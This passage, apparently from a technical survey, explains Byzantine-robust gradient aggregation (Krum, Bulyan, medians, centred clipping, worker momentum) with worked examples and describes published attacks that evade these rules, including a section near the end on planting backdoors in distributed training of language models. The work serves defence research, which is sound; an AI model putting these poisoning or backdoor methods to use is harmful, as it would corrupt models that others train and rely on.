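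Krum uses only one worker's gradient, while Multi-Krum averages the m gradients with the lowest scores. In the example, Multi-Krum with m = 5 averages the five honest values and gets exactly 1.04. With m = 3 it gets 1.03.

For years, practitioners preferred Multi-Krum even though its theory was less developed. In *Byzantine Machine Learning*, Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026) give what they call the first proof that it is robust. However, Damaskinos, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2019) had already proved a weaker form of resilience for m up to n − f − 2 in *AGGREGATHOR*, and *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) proved a related property for a variant that tolerates any f < n/2. The 2026 result is more useful because it quantifies how Multi-Krum compares with other rules.

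Those numbers use the robustness coefficient κ, which builds on *Fixing by Mixing* (2023). A rule has coefficient κ if, for every possible set S of n − f honest workers,

‖F − g_S‖² ≤ κ × the average of ‖g_i − g_S‖² over the workers in S,

where g_S is the mean of their gradients. The condition has to hold for every such set because the server doesn't know which workers are honest. A smaller κ means a smaller error for the same spread among honest gradients.

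No rule can have a κ below f/(n − 2f), which is 0.125 when ten of 100 workers are bad. For the same numbers, Krum's best κ is between 1.2 and 6.6, and Multi-Krum's is between 0.5 and 2.6 if m = n − f, according to formulas by Bareilles and colleagues. Krum's κ stays near 1 or above even with very few bad workers, because Krum outputs a single gradient, which is a poor estimate of the mean. With ten bad workers among 100, the geometric median has a κ of at most 5.1, and so does the coordinate-wise median, because it is a geometric median in each coordinate.

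### Bulyan

*The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium* (2018) describes a weakness of distance-based rules in high dimensions. In a model with a million weights, if each entry of an honest gradient has independent noise of about 0.1, two honest gradients are about 141 apart because the small differences add up. A bad worker can send the honest mean with 90 added to one entry. This gradient is about 135 from each honest gradient, closer than they are to each other, so Krum selects it. One weight then gets an update 900 times the size of the normal noise.

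Bulyan, the remedy proposed in that paper, combines both kinds of rule. It first runs Krum repeatedly, removing the chosen gradient each time, until it has selected n − 2f gradients. It then averages, in each coordinate, the n − 4f selected values closest to their median. This second step removes the single enormous entry that the first may have let through. Damaskinos and colleagues call this strong resilience, meaning that every entry of the result is within a distance of order 1/√d of the corresponding entry in some honest gradient. For the million-weight model, this reduces how far an attacker can shift any one entry by a factor of about a thousand.

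Bulyan needs at least 4f + 3 workers to tolerate f bad ones, so that bad gradients remain a minority among those it selects. Tolerating two bad workers takes at least 11 workers in total, so Bulyan wouldn't work in the example with seven.

| Rule | Condition | Most bad workers among 100 | Result in the example | Order of computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | f = 0 | 0 | −13.5 | nd |
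| Norm clipping, τ = 1.2 | Limits influence only | No fixed number | 0.40 | nd |
| Coordinate-wise median | f < n/2 | 49 | 1.00 | nd·log n |
| Trimmed mean | f ≤ b < n/2 | 49 | 0.97 | nd·log n |
| Geometric median | f < n/2 | 49 | 1.00 | nd per step |
| Krum | n ≥ 2f + 3 | 48 | 1.00 | n²(d + log n) |
| Multi-Krum, m = 5 | n ≥ 2f + 3 | 48 | 1.04 | n²(d + log n) |
| Bulyan | n ≥ 4f + 3 | 24 | Needs 11 workers | n²d, if it reuses the distances |

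With a central server, communication is the same for every rule. Each worker sends d numbers, and the server receives nd.

### Small errors across billions of weights

An error that looks negligible in each entry of a gradient can be large overall. If each of the d entries is off by e, the whole vector is off by e·√d. For a model with 8 billion weights, √d is about 89,000, so an error of 0.00001 per entry adds up to 0.89. If the true gradient has a length of 1, its typical entry is about 0.000011, and the error is nearly as long as the gradient. Colluding workers can choose the signs of the errors so that they all oppose the true gradient.

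The guarantee in terms of κ doesn't prevent this, because it compares the error with the total spread of the honest gradients, which also adds up over all the coordinates. A stricter standard compares the error with the spread in any single direction. If that spread is at most σ and a fraction ε of the workers is bad, the best methods keep the total error on the order of σ√ε. According to *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022), the coordinate-wise median and trimmed mean can't guarantee better than σ√(εd) without further assumptions. For a model with d = 8 billion weights, that worst case is about 89,000 times larger than σ√ε. Attacks that stay within the normal variation of honest gradients exploit this weaker guarantee, though values like −50 don't produce the worst case.

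Methods with the stronger guarantee used to be too slow for large models. *A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator* (2025) presents one whose computing time grows almost in proportion to the size of the input. In the paper's experiments, the method neutralised many existing attacks and reduced accuracy only slightly when there was no attack.

AdamW rescales each weight's update, so a tiny error can move a weight a long way if the true gradient is even smaller. *Bant* (Molodtsov, Medyakov and colleagues, 2026) notes that research on Byzantine workers often covers only simple gradient descent, not optimisers such as Adam.

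### What the rules cost when nobody attacks

Robust rules make training less efficient at every step, even when there is no attack. This is partly because they make less use of honest data than averaging does, so the model needs more training.

Averaging n independent gradients divides the variance of their noise by n. With Krum, however, an update from 100 workers is about as noisy as an update from one, so Damaskinos and colleagues recommend Multi-Krum with the largest safe m. If all 100 workers are honest, Multi-Krum with f = 10 and m = n − f discards ten gradients and raises the variance by about 11%. For noise with a bell-shaped distribution, the median has 57% more variance than the mean, and a trimmed mean that drops 10% at each end has about 6% more. The geometric median adds very little variance when the model has many weights and all workers have similar noise, because the honest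 gradients are then about equally far from the centre and count almost equally.

The rules can also remove useful signals. In many language models, the weights that represent a word at the input get a gradient of zero from any batch without that word. If only two of seven honest workers see a rare word, they might send 0.7 while the others send 0. The mean is 0.2, but the median and the trimmed mean with b = 2 are both 0, so the model learns nothing about the word in that step. Molodtsov and colleagues mention a similar failure that occurs without any attack when some classes of data are much rarer than others. Nearest-neighbour mixing reduces such losses by averaging each gradient with those closest to it before applying the rule.

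Mixed hardware adds another bias, against slow GPUs. If a slow GPU gets half as many examples as a fast one, its gradient has twice the variance and usually lies further from the others. In the earlier pool of eight fast and eight slow GPUs, with f = 6 and m = 10, Multi-Krum would normally keep the gradients from all eight fast GPUs and only two slow ones, discarding 60 of the 240 examples at every step even though all the machines are honest. Giving larger batches more weight would correct for the difference in noise, but would also let a bad worker gain influence by overstating its batch size.

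These rules also take extra machine time. In 2019, Damaskinos and colleagues measured an overhead of 19% for Multi-Krum and 43% for Bulyan over ordinary TensorFlow, a software library for machine learning, with no attackers present. Later measurements disagree about which rules are slow. In a small federated-learning test, *SpectralKrum* (2025) found that Krum-type rules added modest time and median-type rules took significantly longer. *PRoVeFL* (2026), which runs the rules on hidden inputs with 10 to 200 participants, found that Krum was slow because it compares every pair, while the trimmed mean scaled better. The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of workers, so Krum adds little time only in small groups.

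Arithmetic is unlikely to be the obstacle for large language models. With 100 workers and 8 billion weights, Krum compares 4,950 pairs of gradients, which takes about 1.2 × 10¹⁴ operations. A training step on 8 million tokens takes about 4 × 10¹⁷ operations, by the usual estimate of six per weight and token, so Krum would add about 0.03%. But it would have to read 3.2 terabytes of gradients at 32-bit precision, more than any single GPU can hold at once.

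Researchers have published few measurements on language models, so this estimate can't replace a test. In one of the rare examples, *Byzantine-Robust Optimization under (L_0, L_1)-Smoothness*, Bolatov, Horváth and colleagues (2026) trained a small GPT model that predicts text one character at a time. They combined rules such as Krum, the geometric median and the trimmed mean with a method that gives every update the same length. This combination withstood attacks better than versions without the normalisation. Because the experiment tested learning under attack in a small model, it gives little indication of how much time a robust rule would add to training a model with billions of weights. The 19% and 43% from 2019 don't indicate that either.

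### All-reduce, compression and changing membership

Collecting every gradient in one place is slow. With 100 workers and 8 billion weights, a server with a 100-gigabit-per-second connection needs 256 seconds to receive all 3.2 terabytes of gradients. An efficient all-reduce takes about 5 seconds over links of the same speed, because each worker sends and receives only about 64 gigabytes.

All-reduce is fast because workers can add up partial sums in any order. Medians don't combine this way. If the two bad workers in the example each form a group of their own and the five honest ones form a third, the group medians are −50, −50 and 1.0, whose median is −50. *Byzantine Accountability Without Consensus* (2026) calls this kind of obstacle non-foldability and notes that the guarantees for Krum and the trimmed mean assume a coordinator that sees all n contributions.

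Dividing the weights into blocks and assigning each block to a different machine avoids the bottleneck. Each machine collects its block of the gradient from every worker, computes the median or trimmed mean, and sends the result to all of them. The traffic per worker is about the same as for an all-reduce. Krum also works this way, because the squared distance between two gradients is the sum of their squared distances over the blocks. The machines only need to exchange small tables of these partial distances.

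A bad machine can return any result for its block. Pluralis's own averaging machines didn't pose that risk. They already received each worker's weights separately, so they could have applied a robust rule without extra traffic. A run without trusted machines would have to check the results or compute them more than once.

*GISKARD* (Touat, Sabater and colleagues, 2026) shows how to compute an approximate median from sums. The participants count how many of their values are at or below a trial number, then raise the number if the count falls short of a majority and lower it otherwise. For example, if only two of seven values are at or below 0, the median must be higher. Each further count halves the remaining range. A false report from one worker changes the count by only one, which does no more harm than sending an extreme value.

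Sixteen such rounds narrow the range by a factor of 65,536. With 100 workers, each count needs 7 bits, so all the rounds together take 112 bits per weight, compared with 32 bits for sending the weight's gradient once. A bad worker in an ordinary all-reduce could also falsify other workers' counts, so Giskard assigns the counting to small committees that use cryptography to check and hide the inputs. It works as long as fewer than a quarter of participants are bad. In tests with up to a million participants, the largest communication load on any participant was nearly a thousand times smaller than with Giskard's closest competitor. Those tests addressed the number of participants, but a model with billions of weights would also multiply the work in every round.

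Compression conflicts with robust rules for a different reason. When participants send only their largest entries, as in the method of Obeidi and colleagues, they may choose different entries, leaving most weights with values from few participants or none. Treating the missing values as zeros makes the median zero for almost every weight. Taking the median of only the values received lets a bad participant control any weight for which it is the only sender.

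*Reconciling Communication Compression and Byzantine-Robustness in Distributed Learning* (2025) has all workers send the same gradient entries, so that the averaging rule always has n values to compare. Combined with momentum, this gave a robustness guarantee and large savings in communication on standard benchmark tasks. However, a shared choice can't include every worker's largest entries.

An averaging rule can also lose its guarantee during a run if workers disconnect. *Temporal Exposure to Byzantine Vulnerability Under Intermittent Participation in Federated Learning* (2026) stresses that conditions such as n ≥ 2f + 3 apply to the workers active in each round. With 16 workers, Krum tolerates six bad ones, but if two honest workers disconnect, the remaining 14 are one short of the 15 required. The proof then no longer applies, although the update may still be usable, depending on what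 the bad workers send.

In a pipeline, each stage must meet the condition on its own. In a stage with 16 workers, seven attackers exceed Krum's limit and four exceed Bulyan's, even if the whole run has hundreds of honest workers.

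## Small coordinated errors and defences that use past gradients

The median, Krum and similar rules stop a value of −50 because it lies far outside the spread of honest gradients. A bad gradient inside the spread resembles an honest one, and the rules' guarantees allow errors roughly as large as the spread. Two papers from 2019 showed that errors this small can ruin training if the bad workers coordinate them.

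### Shifts within the normal spread

In *A Little Is Enough*, Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019) had all the bad workers send the same vector, which was the honest mean with every entry shifted by about one standard deviation. In the example with seven workers, the five honest values have a mean of 1.04 and a standard deviation of about 0.10. The table shows what happens if the two bad workers send 0.94 instead of −50.

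| Rule | Both send −50 | Both send 0.94 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | −13.5 | 1.01 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Trimmed mean, b = 2 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Krum | 1.00 | 0.94 |

Krum now selects a bad value. The two bad values are identical and lie close to the honest 0.9 and 1.0, so each scores 0.0052, lower than the best honest value's 0.0072. The plain average comes closest to the honest mean because it dilutes the two bad values with five honest ones.

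An error of 0.1 is harmless here because the honest workers nearly agree. But with small batches, the noise in a gradient is often larger than the gradient. If the true gradient for a weight is 0.1 and the standard deviation is 1, a downward shift of one standard deviation turns 0.1 into −0.9.

Attackers who control more workers can shift their values further. To control the median, they need enough honest workers whose values lie further out than their own. With 24 bad workers among 50, two such honest workers are enough. Baruch and colleagues calculated that the bad workers could then shift their values by 1.75 standard deviations. *Byzantines can also Learn from History* (Özfatura, Özfatura and colleagues, 2022) gives a version of the formula that counts only the 26 honest workers, which lowers the shift to about 1.43. If all workers draw on the same data, the attackers can estimate the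 mean and spread from their own machines, without seeing anyone else's gradients.

Baruch and colleagues tested the attack on a network that 51 workers trained to sort small photographs into ten classes (the CIFAR-10 dataset). A fifth of the workers were bad and shifted every entry by one standard deviation. Accuracy dropped by 66% with Krum, 52% with Bulyan, 45% with a trimmed mean and 28% with the plain average. These must be relative losses, since the network reached only 59.6% without an attack, so the remaining accuracy was about 20%, 29%, 33% and 43% respectively. With Krum, the network lost a third of its accuracy even when 5% of the workers were bad.

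Bulyan did worse than the trimmed mean because its first step can discard honest gradients and keep the bad ones. With 12 bad workers among 51, that step keeps 27 gradients. If those 27 include all 12 bad ones, the share of bad gradients rises from 24% to 44% before the second step.

### Updates that point the wrong way

An aggregation rule can keep the error small and still move the weights in the wrong direction. *Fall of Empires* (Xie, Koyejo and Gupta, 2019) argues that training depends on the inner product (the sum of the products of matching entries) of the true gradient g and the aggregated result F. If it is negative, a small update using F raises the loss. Near a minimum, the true gradient shrinks towards zero but the noise does not, so an error that was tolerable early in training can later outweigh the gradient.

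In one example for the median, three honest workers send −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, which have a mean of 0.1. Two bad workers send −4 and −2, and the median becomes −0.1. Any two bad values below all the honest ones would have the same effect. With 12 bad workers among 25, this tactic makes the median equal to the lowest of the 13 honest values. If the noise is normally distributed, that value is on average 1.67 standard deviations below the mean. The median then has the wrong sign, on average, for every weight whose gradient is smaller in size than 1.67 standard deviations of the noise.

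Krum withstands large opposing values but not small ones. Suppose six honest workers send 0, 0.02, 0.14, 0.26, 0.38 and 0.5, and three bad workers all send −0.1. Krum selects −0.1 because its score of 0.0244 is lower than the best honest score of 0.0304, even though the honest mean is 0.22.

Xie and colleagues tried both tactics on CIFAR-10 with 25 workers. The bad workers sent the honest mean multiplied by a negative number. Training failed under the median with 12 bad workers and under Krum with 11, the largest numbers the two rules tolerate in theory. Krum failed when the multiplier was small but worked when it was large. Blanchard and colleagues had tested Krum only against a large multiplier, which explains why it had looked safe.

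With fewer bad workers, this attack mostly slows training. If five of 25 workers send −0.2 times the honest mean, the plain average still points in the same direction as the honest mean and has 76% of its length.

### The limit of rules that use a single round

Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, argued that no rule of this kind can fully stop such attacks. Their argument rests on four premises:

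- Honest gradients are noisy, because each worker computes on a different random batch.
- A bad worker can add a shift smaller than this noise. In any single round, its gradient is then a plausible honest one.
- The median, the trimmed mean, Krum and Bulyan use only the current round's values, and their result doesn't depend on which worker sent which value. They therefore can't check whether a worker has deviated in the same direction before.
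- Honest noise is independent from round to round and largely cancels, while a steady shift adds up. After t rounds, the noise has grown by a factor of √t and the shift by a factor of t. A shift a tenth as large as the noise catches up with it after 100 rounds and is ten times larger after 10,000.

A cleverer calculation on the same values wouldn't help, as a simple case shows. Suppose that in every round about ten of 100 workers send 3 for some weight and the rest send 0. All the workers could be honest, with a rare kind of text in a tenth of the batches, in which case the true gradient is 0.3. Or a fixed group of bad workers could be sending all the 3s, varying their number as chance would, in which case the true gradient is 0. A rule that uses only the list of values gives the same answer in both cases, so in every round it is wrong by at least 0.15 in one of them. A record of which workers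 sent which values would distinguish the cases, because in the first the 3s come from different workers each round.

Karimireddy and colleagues proved a general version. For every rule that ignores who sent which value, there is a training problem on which the loss stays above its minimum by at least an amount of order δσ²/μ. Here δ is the fraction of bad workers, σ² is the variance of the noise, and μ measures how sharply the loss curves around its minimum. Training for longer doesn't remove this error if there are enough bad workers for the number of rounds. Larger batches reduce it by lowering σ². This is a worst-case result, so a rule may still do well on a particular problem.

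An experiment by Özfatura and colleagues supports the premise that small shifts do harm by accumulating over rounds. They repeated the attack from *A Little Is Enough* against the trimmed mean but reversed the sign of the shift every round. Each shift was as large as before, yet training converged normally.

### Worker momentum

The remedy that Karimireddy and colleagues propose is for each worker to send a running average of its gradients instead of the latest one. Worker i updates this average, its momentum, as

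m_i(t) = β·m_i(t−1) + (1 − β)·g_i(t),

where β is between 0 and 1. With β = 0.9, the momentum averages over roughly the last ten gradients, and with β = 0.99 over roughly the last hundred.

Averaging shrinks independent noise. After many steps, the variance of the momentum is (1 − β)/(1 + β) times that of a single gradient, so the standard deviation falls to 23% at β = 0.9 and to 7% at β = 0.99. A constant shift doesn't shrink, because the average of equal shifts is the same shift. A bad worker whose gradients were one standard deviation from the mean would therefore be more than four standard deviations away after averaging at β = 0.9.

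The attackers can respond by measuring the spread of the momenta and shifting by that amount instead. Momentum therefore limits them to a shift about four times smaller at β = 0.9 and 14 times smaller at β = 0.99, but it doesn't identify them. This only helps if the workers do the averaging. If the server averages over time after it has combined the gradients, the shift has already passed through the robust rule.

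Karimireddy and colleagues proved that worker momentum, combined with a suitable robust rule, removes the permanent error if all workers draw on the same data. Up to constants, their bound on the average squared length of the gradient after T steps is √(σ²(1/n + δ)/T). With 100 workers, ten of them bad, 1/n + δ is 0.11 instead of 0.01, so reaching the same bound takes 11 times as many steps as without bad workers. Adding honest workers helps mainly by lowering δ.

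The method also has practical drawbacks. Older gradients in the average were computed at older weights, so a high β has an effect similar to staleness. In a run with churn, honest newcomers also stand out. If a newcomer's momentum starts at zero and β is 0.99, it reaches only 63% of its full length after 100 steps. Scaling it up corrects the length but also enlarges the noise.

More basically, defences that use past gradients assume that the same workers stay bad throughout training. Karimireddy and colleagues show that if different workers can be bad in each round, their lower bound applies to every method, whether or not it uses past gradients. They suggest registering participants in advance. A permissionless run that lets a participant return under a new name loses part of this protection.

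### Centred clipping

Karimireddy and colleagues combined worker momentum with a rule called centred clipping. The server starts from a centre v, usually the previous round's result, and limits how far each worker can pull away from it:

F = v + (1/n)·Σ (m_i − v)·min(1, τ/‖m_i − v‖).

The server uses a momentum unchanged if it lies within the radius τ of the centre. If it lies further away, the server shortens the difference between the momentum and the centre to length τ and keeps its direction.

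Suppose five honest workers send 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, two bad workers each send −50, and the server uses a centre of 1.0 and a radius of 0.3. The honest differences from the centre are −0.1, 0, 0, 0.1 and 0.2, which add up to 0.2. Each bad difference is −51, which the server shortens to −0.3. The differences now total 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4, so the result is 1.0 − 0.4/7, or about 0.94. Ordinary norm clipping with a threshold of 1.2 gave 0.40 on the same numbers. Measuring from a centre near the honest values allows a much smaller radius, which leaves the bad workers less influence.

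A poor centre removes this advantage. If the server starts from 0 with the same radius, it shortens the honest values to 0.3 as well, and the result is only 0.13. The server can repeat the calculation, using each result as the next centre, but this doesn't help once the centre is good. In the example, further passes lower the result from 0.94 towards 0.92, because the two bad workers pull it down again each time.

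If the bad workers send 0.94 instead of −50, all seven values lie within the clipping radius, so centred clipping returns their plain average, 1.01. Clipping limits only large errors, so training relies on averaging and worker momentum to reduce the small ones.

Karimireddy and colleagues tested the combination on CIFAR-10 with 25 workers. Five were bad, except in tests of the attack from *Fall of Empires*, which used 11 bad workers. Momentum generally improved every rule they tried. Centred clipping did best in almost all the tests, and its results under both 2019 attacks came very close to those of attack-free training.

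Centred clipping also preserved rare signals that some other robust rules lose even without an attacker. In one test, half of the training images showed one digit, a quarter showed another, and the remaining digits were rarer still. The median, the geometric median and Krum could reach only 75% accuracy, the combined share of the two most common digits, while centred clipping and the trimmed mean also learned the rarer ones.

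The rule needs little computation because the server doesn't compare pairs of workers. It can also work inside an all-reduce whose participants verify one another's results. But its formal guarantee is weak. The proof covers at most 10% bad workers, and its error bound includes a constant factor of 4,000, though Karimireddy and colleagues did not try to lower it.

### Choosing the radius

In the worked example, a radius of 3 instead of 0.3 would let the two bad workers drag the result down to 0.17. A radius of 0.05 would keep the result at 0.99, but it could move by at most 0.05 per round, so it would lag behind if the true gradient changed quickly.

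In theory, the radius should match the spread of the honest updates, which depends on the batch size, the momentum and the stage of training. Karimireddy and colleagues reduce it in proportion to 1 − β. *Unified Breakdown Analysis for Byzantine Robust Gossip* adds that the threshold minimising one standard error bound depends on exactly which workers are honest. It is unclear how much of the guarantee still holds if the server only estimates that threshold.

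Experimental results differ on how much the choice of radius matters. Karimireddy and colleagues tried radii of 0.1, 10 and 1,000 without momentum and found that accuracy hardly changed. *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Learning via ClippedGossip* (2022) also found similar performance for radii from 0.1 to 10, in a network of two groups, each with five honest workers and one bad one. The paper still recommends an adaptive radius, which each worker calculates from its distances to its closest neighbours.

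Özfatura and colleagues found that training was much more sensitive to the radius. With a radius of 0.1, β = 0.99 and different data on each worker, training failed to reach normal accuracy even without attackers. With a radius of 10 or more, it was more likely to diverge. *Delayed Momentum Aggregation* (2025) reports that a related method, which clips changes in momentum, had the worst accuracy in a comparison without attackers. It attributes this to a bias from clipping that only careful tuning can avoid. Tuning takes a lot of compute for a large language model, because each trial is a training run. The spread also changes as the loss falls, so a radius that works early in training may not work later.

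### An attack on the centre

Centred clipping has a more specific weakness because attackers can work out the centre. The server changes the shared weights by the learning rate times its latest result, so anyone who compares two successive versions of the weights can recover that result, which is the next centre. Earlier attacks placed their gradients near the current honest mean, but Özfatura and colleagues placed theirs within the clipping radius of the centre, where the server doesn't shorten them. They also made the errors perpendicular to the direction of recent updates and kept them consistent from round to round.

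With five bad workers among 25, this attack reduced accuracy by nearly 35% on CIFAR-10 and by 40% on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. Both results used β = 0.99, the setting that had worked best against the earlier attacks. On an easier set of clothing images, accuracy fell by 5% to 7%. High momentum helped the attackers in one respect, by making the server's results change slowly. Errors built around those results therefore also kept a steady direction and accumulated.

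Checking angles instead of distances wouldn't have exposed the attackers. With a radius of 0.1 and β = 0.9, the bad updates had an average cosine similarity of 0.77 to the centre, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. The honest updates reached only 0.2, so they would have looked more suspicious than the bad ones.

Özfatura and colleagues propose making the centre less predictable. The server sorts the workers into small, partly random groups and clips each group's average in turn, moving the centre after each one. With β = 0.9, this brought accuracy on CIFAR-10 close to its attack-free level under all the attacks they tested. They designed both the attack and the defence, and didn't test an attacker who adapts to the moving centre.

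### Updates of fixed length

Bolatov and colleagues keep worker momentum and a robust rule but change what the server does with the result. Their method, Byz-NSGDM, divides the aggregated momentum v by its own length before the step:

w(t+1) = w(t) − γ·v/‖v‖.

Every step then has length γ, whatever the workers send. This removes one effect of the attack from *Fall of Empires*. If opposing updates shrink the average to 76% of its length without changing its direction, the normalised step is the same as it would be without the attack. But normalisation can't correct a wrong direction, and near a minimum it scales a vector that is mostly error up to length γ. The step size γ therefore has to shrink over time.

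Bolatov and colleagues proved convergence under a weaker condition than usual, which allows the loss to curve more sharply where its gradient is large. After K steps, the smallest expected gradient length is at most a term of order 1/K^(1/4) plus a remaining error of 4κζ. κ measures the quality of the robust rule and is defined slightly differently from the coefficient used to compare Krum and Multi-Krum. ζ measures how much the workers' data differ, so the remaining error disappears if the data are alike.

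The Byz-NSGDM experiments trained a small character-predicting GPT, with four layers and about 0.4 million weights, on a million characters of Shakespeare. Three of the 20 workers were attackers. Guessing at random among the 65 possible characters gives a perplexity of 65. Under the attack from *A Little Is Enough*, Byz-NSGDM reached 10.6 to 10.7 with all three robust rules tested. Across all the attacks, every method ended between about 10 and 12.6, so normalisation made only a modest difference. The main results include no run without attackers, so they don't show how much damage remained. Pluralis-8B has about 20,000 times as many weights as this model.

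Malinovsky, Demidovich and Richtárik (2026) report a larger test in *Byzantine-Robust Muon*. Muon is a recent optimiser that treats each layer's weights as a matrix and gives the different directions of its update roughly equal size. They combined it with worker momentum at β = 0.9 and a geometric median over small groups of workers. When used to train a language model of 38 million weights on simple stories, this combination reached lower perplexity than ordinary and normalised gradient steps under the attacks tested.

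Their most severe tests used an image classifier with five attackers and data that differed between machines. The accuracy of normalised momentum, which resembles Byz-NSGDM, fell from 49.0% to 34.4% under the attack from *A Little Is Enough*. Muon's fell from 88.0% to 74.0% under an attack that adapted during training. In a separate experiment, the attackers could try four candidate messages on the server's current rule before choosing one. Accuracy then fell from 88.1% to 36.5% with the geometric median and from 88.7% to 10.0% with the plain average. Under milder attacks, averaging did at least as well as the geometric median.

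*Accelerating Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning with Compressed Communication via Double Momentum* (2026) refines momentum by applying the running average twice. On a small classification task with eight bad workers out of 20, the loss fell quickly. An older method also converged quickly but fluctuated under attack.

### Hidden behaviour

All these defences are meant to keep the loss falling. An attacker who slows a run or stops it from converging makes the operator pay for extra training, but the operator can see that the model is failing to learn. Baruch and colleagues point out that the operator can then block groups of workers and watch whether the model recovers. With a backdoor, the operator doesn't see this warning sign.

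The same small shifts can plant a backdoor. In another CIFAR-10 test by Baruch and colleagues, 12 of 51 workers steered the network towards a chosen answer whenever a pattern appeared in the corner of an image. Their updates stayed within about 0.2 standard deviations of the honest workers' mean.

| Rule | Accuracy on ordinary images | Images with the pattern that got the attacker's answer |
|---|---|---|
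| Plain average | 59.1% | 7.3% |
| Trimmed mean | 55.6% | 80.7% |
| Krum | 52.5% | 95.1% |
| Bulyan | 51.9% | 84.3% |

Without an attack, the network reached 59.6%. An operator who didn't know that figure would have had little reason to suspect a network that scored 55.6%. Plain averaging did best again, but it isn't safe either. In a test on handwritten digits with stronger settings, the backdoor worked on every marked image under plain averaging, and accuracy on ordinary images was still 95.6%.

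Worker momentum limits small coordinated shifts, but its convergence guarantees cover only the average loss. Karimireddy and colleagues treat backdoors as a separate, open problem.

*Ghost in the Cloud* (Tang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) showed that a single participant can plant hidden behaviour in a language model that several sites train together. In tests on three widely used models that already had safety training, the attack succeeded 80% of the time without lowering performance on ordinary tasks. The defences measured the performance of submitted models and examined their answers to harmful requests. Both methods had been effective against simpler attacks, but they detected this one only 7% of the time. That figure applies to finding backdoors by testing submitted models, and doesn't measure the effect of worker momentum or centred clipping.

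## When honest machines disagree

An honest worker's gradient can be far from the others when the worker holds different data, read the weights many updates ago, or used a smaller batch because its machine is slow. Rules like Krum and the median depend only on the values they receive, so they can treat any of these workers like an attacker.

The three causes develop differently over time. Suppose a worker's loss for a single weight w is ½(w − c)², where c is the value that best fits its data. Its gradient is then w − c. If w is now 2 and most workers have c = 1, those workers send gradients of about 1.

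- A worker whose data have c = 4 sends −2. It will differ from the others by 3 in every round, however long training lasts.
- A worker that read the weight when it was 3 sends 2. This gap closes as the weight settles.
- A worker with a quarter of the usual batch has twice the usual random error. The error is sometimes positive and sometimes negative, so it largely cancels over many rounds.

Larger batches or momentum reduce the noise, and fresher weights remove the lag, but neither makes different data agree.

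### What robust rules discard

Suppose 20 workers use a rule that tolerates four bad ones, and 16 send 0 while four send 1. The 16 could be the honest group. Because they agree perfectly, any rule with a finite robustness coefficient κ, which limits its error in proportion to the spread of the honest gradients, has to return 0. If all 20 are in fact honest, the correct answer is 0.2, and the rule has ignored the data of four honest workers. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD* (Ruan, Wang and Liu, 2026) cites the general result for n workers and a rule that tolerates f bad ones: without any attack, the worst-case squared error is at least f/(n − f) times the gradients' average squared distance from their mean. In this example, that factor is a quarter.

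In *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020) measured this loss on handwritten digits. They made some digits much rarer than others and divided the images among 20 honest workers so that different workers held different digits. Plain averaging reached 98.8% accuracy, but the median reached only 80.4%, because the model learned the two or three most common digits and ignored the rest. Larger batches solve this problem when every worker has the same mix of data, but they didn't help here, because a larger batch of the same digit is no more like the other workers' batches.

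An attacker can exploit the same weakness without sending anything false. In the mimic attack described by Karimireddy and colleagues, all the bad workers copy one honest worker, making its data look more typical than it is. No filter can tell the copies from the original by their content. When five of the 25 workers were bad, Krum's accuracy fell to 37.3%, while plain averaging reached 92.7%.

Slow workers can lose their influence in a similar way. Suppose five fast workers send 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, and two slow ones, using older weights, both send 1.6. A trimmed mean with b = 2 drops both slow values. If this happens in every round, the run wastes the slow machines' computation and, as with backup workers, any data that only they hold. Gradients from small batches can be dropped too, as in the pool of fast and slow GPUs where Multi-Krum kept only two of the eight slow workers' gradients.

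In asynchronous training, faster workers also have more influence. *Weight for Robustness* (2025) therefore counts bad updates instead of bad workers, and assumes that fewer than half of all updates are bad. One attacker among ten workers breaks this condition if it sends ten updates for every one from each honest worker, since it then supplies 10 of every 19. *Robustifying Asynchronous SGD via Soft Throttling* (2026) points out that such flooding can also make staleness arbitrarily large, since every accepted update ages the gradients that honest workers are still computing. Earlier methods mostly assumed that this would not happen. The paper proposes an algorithm that throttles workers and sometimes restarts.

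### Measuring the disagreement

Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, describe differences in data with two numbers, G and B. If g_i is honest worker i's gradient on all its data and g is the mean over the honest workers, then for every setting of the weights,

the average of ‖g_i − g‖² ≤ G² + B²·‖g‖².

G measures the disagreement that remains at the best weights, where the mean gradient g is zero. B measures how quickly disagreement grows with the length of g. For example, if one worker's loss is ½w² and another's doesn't depend on w, their gradients are w and 0. The mean is w/2, and each gradient is w/2 away from it, so G = 0 and B = 1. Older theory used G alone, but no finite G is large enough even in this simple case, because the distance w/2 has no upper limit.

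These numbers show how far training can get. By the definition of κ, a rule's squared error is at most κ(G² + B²‖g‖²). As long as this is less than ‖g‖², the error is shorter than the gradient and the update still points downhill. Rearranging gives the condition

‖g‖² > κG²/(1 − κB²).

Once the gradient is shorter than this, the error may cancel it and training can stall. With the smallest possible κ, which is f/(n − 2f), the limit becomes f/(n − (2 + B²)f) × G².

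With n = 20, f = 4 and B = 0, the factor is 4/12, or one third. If G is 3, the guarantee stops at a squared gradient length of 3, or a gradient length of about 1.7. Allouah and colleagues also proved that no algorithm, however long it trains, can guarantee a squared gradient length below a quarter of this limit.

The formula also gives the breakdown point, the fraction of bad workers at which every guarantee ends. This happens when n = (2 + B²)f, so the breakdown point is 1/(2 + B²).

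| B | Breakdown point | Most bad workers among 20 | Factor on G² when f = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 9 | 1/3 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 6 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 1/6 | 3 | No guarantee |

### Why no rule can do better

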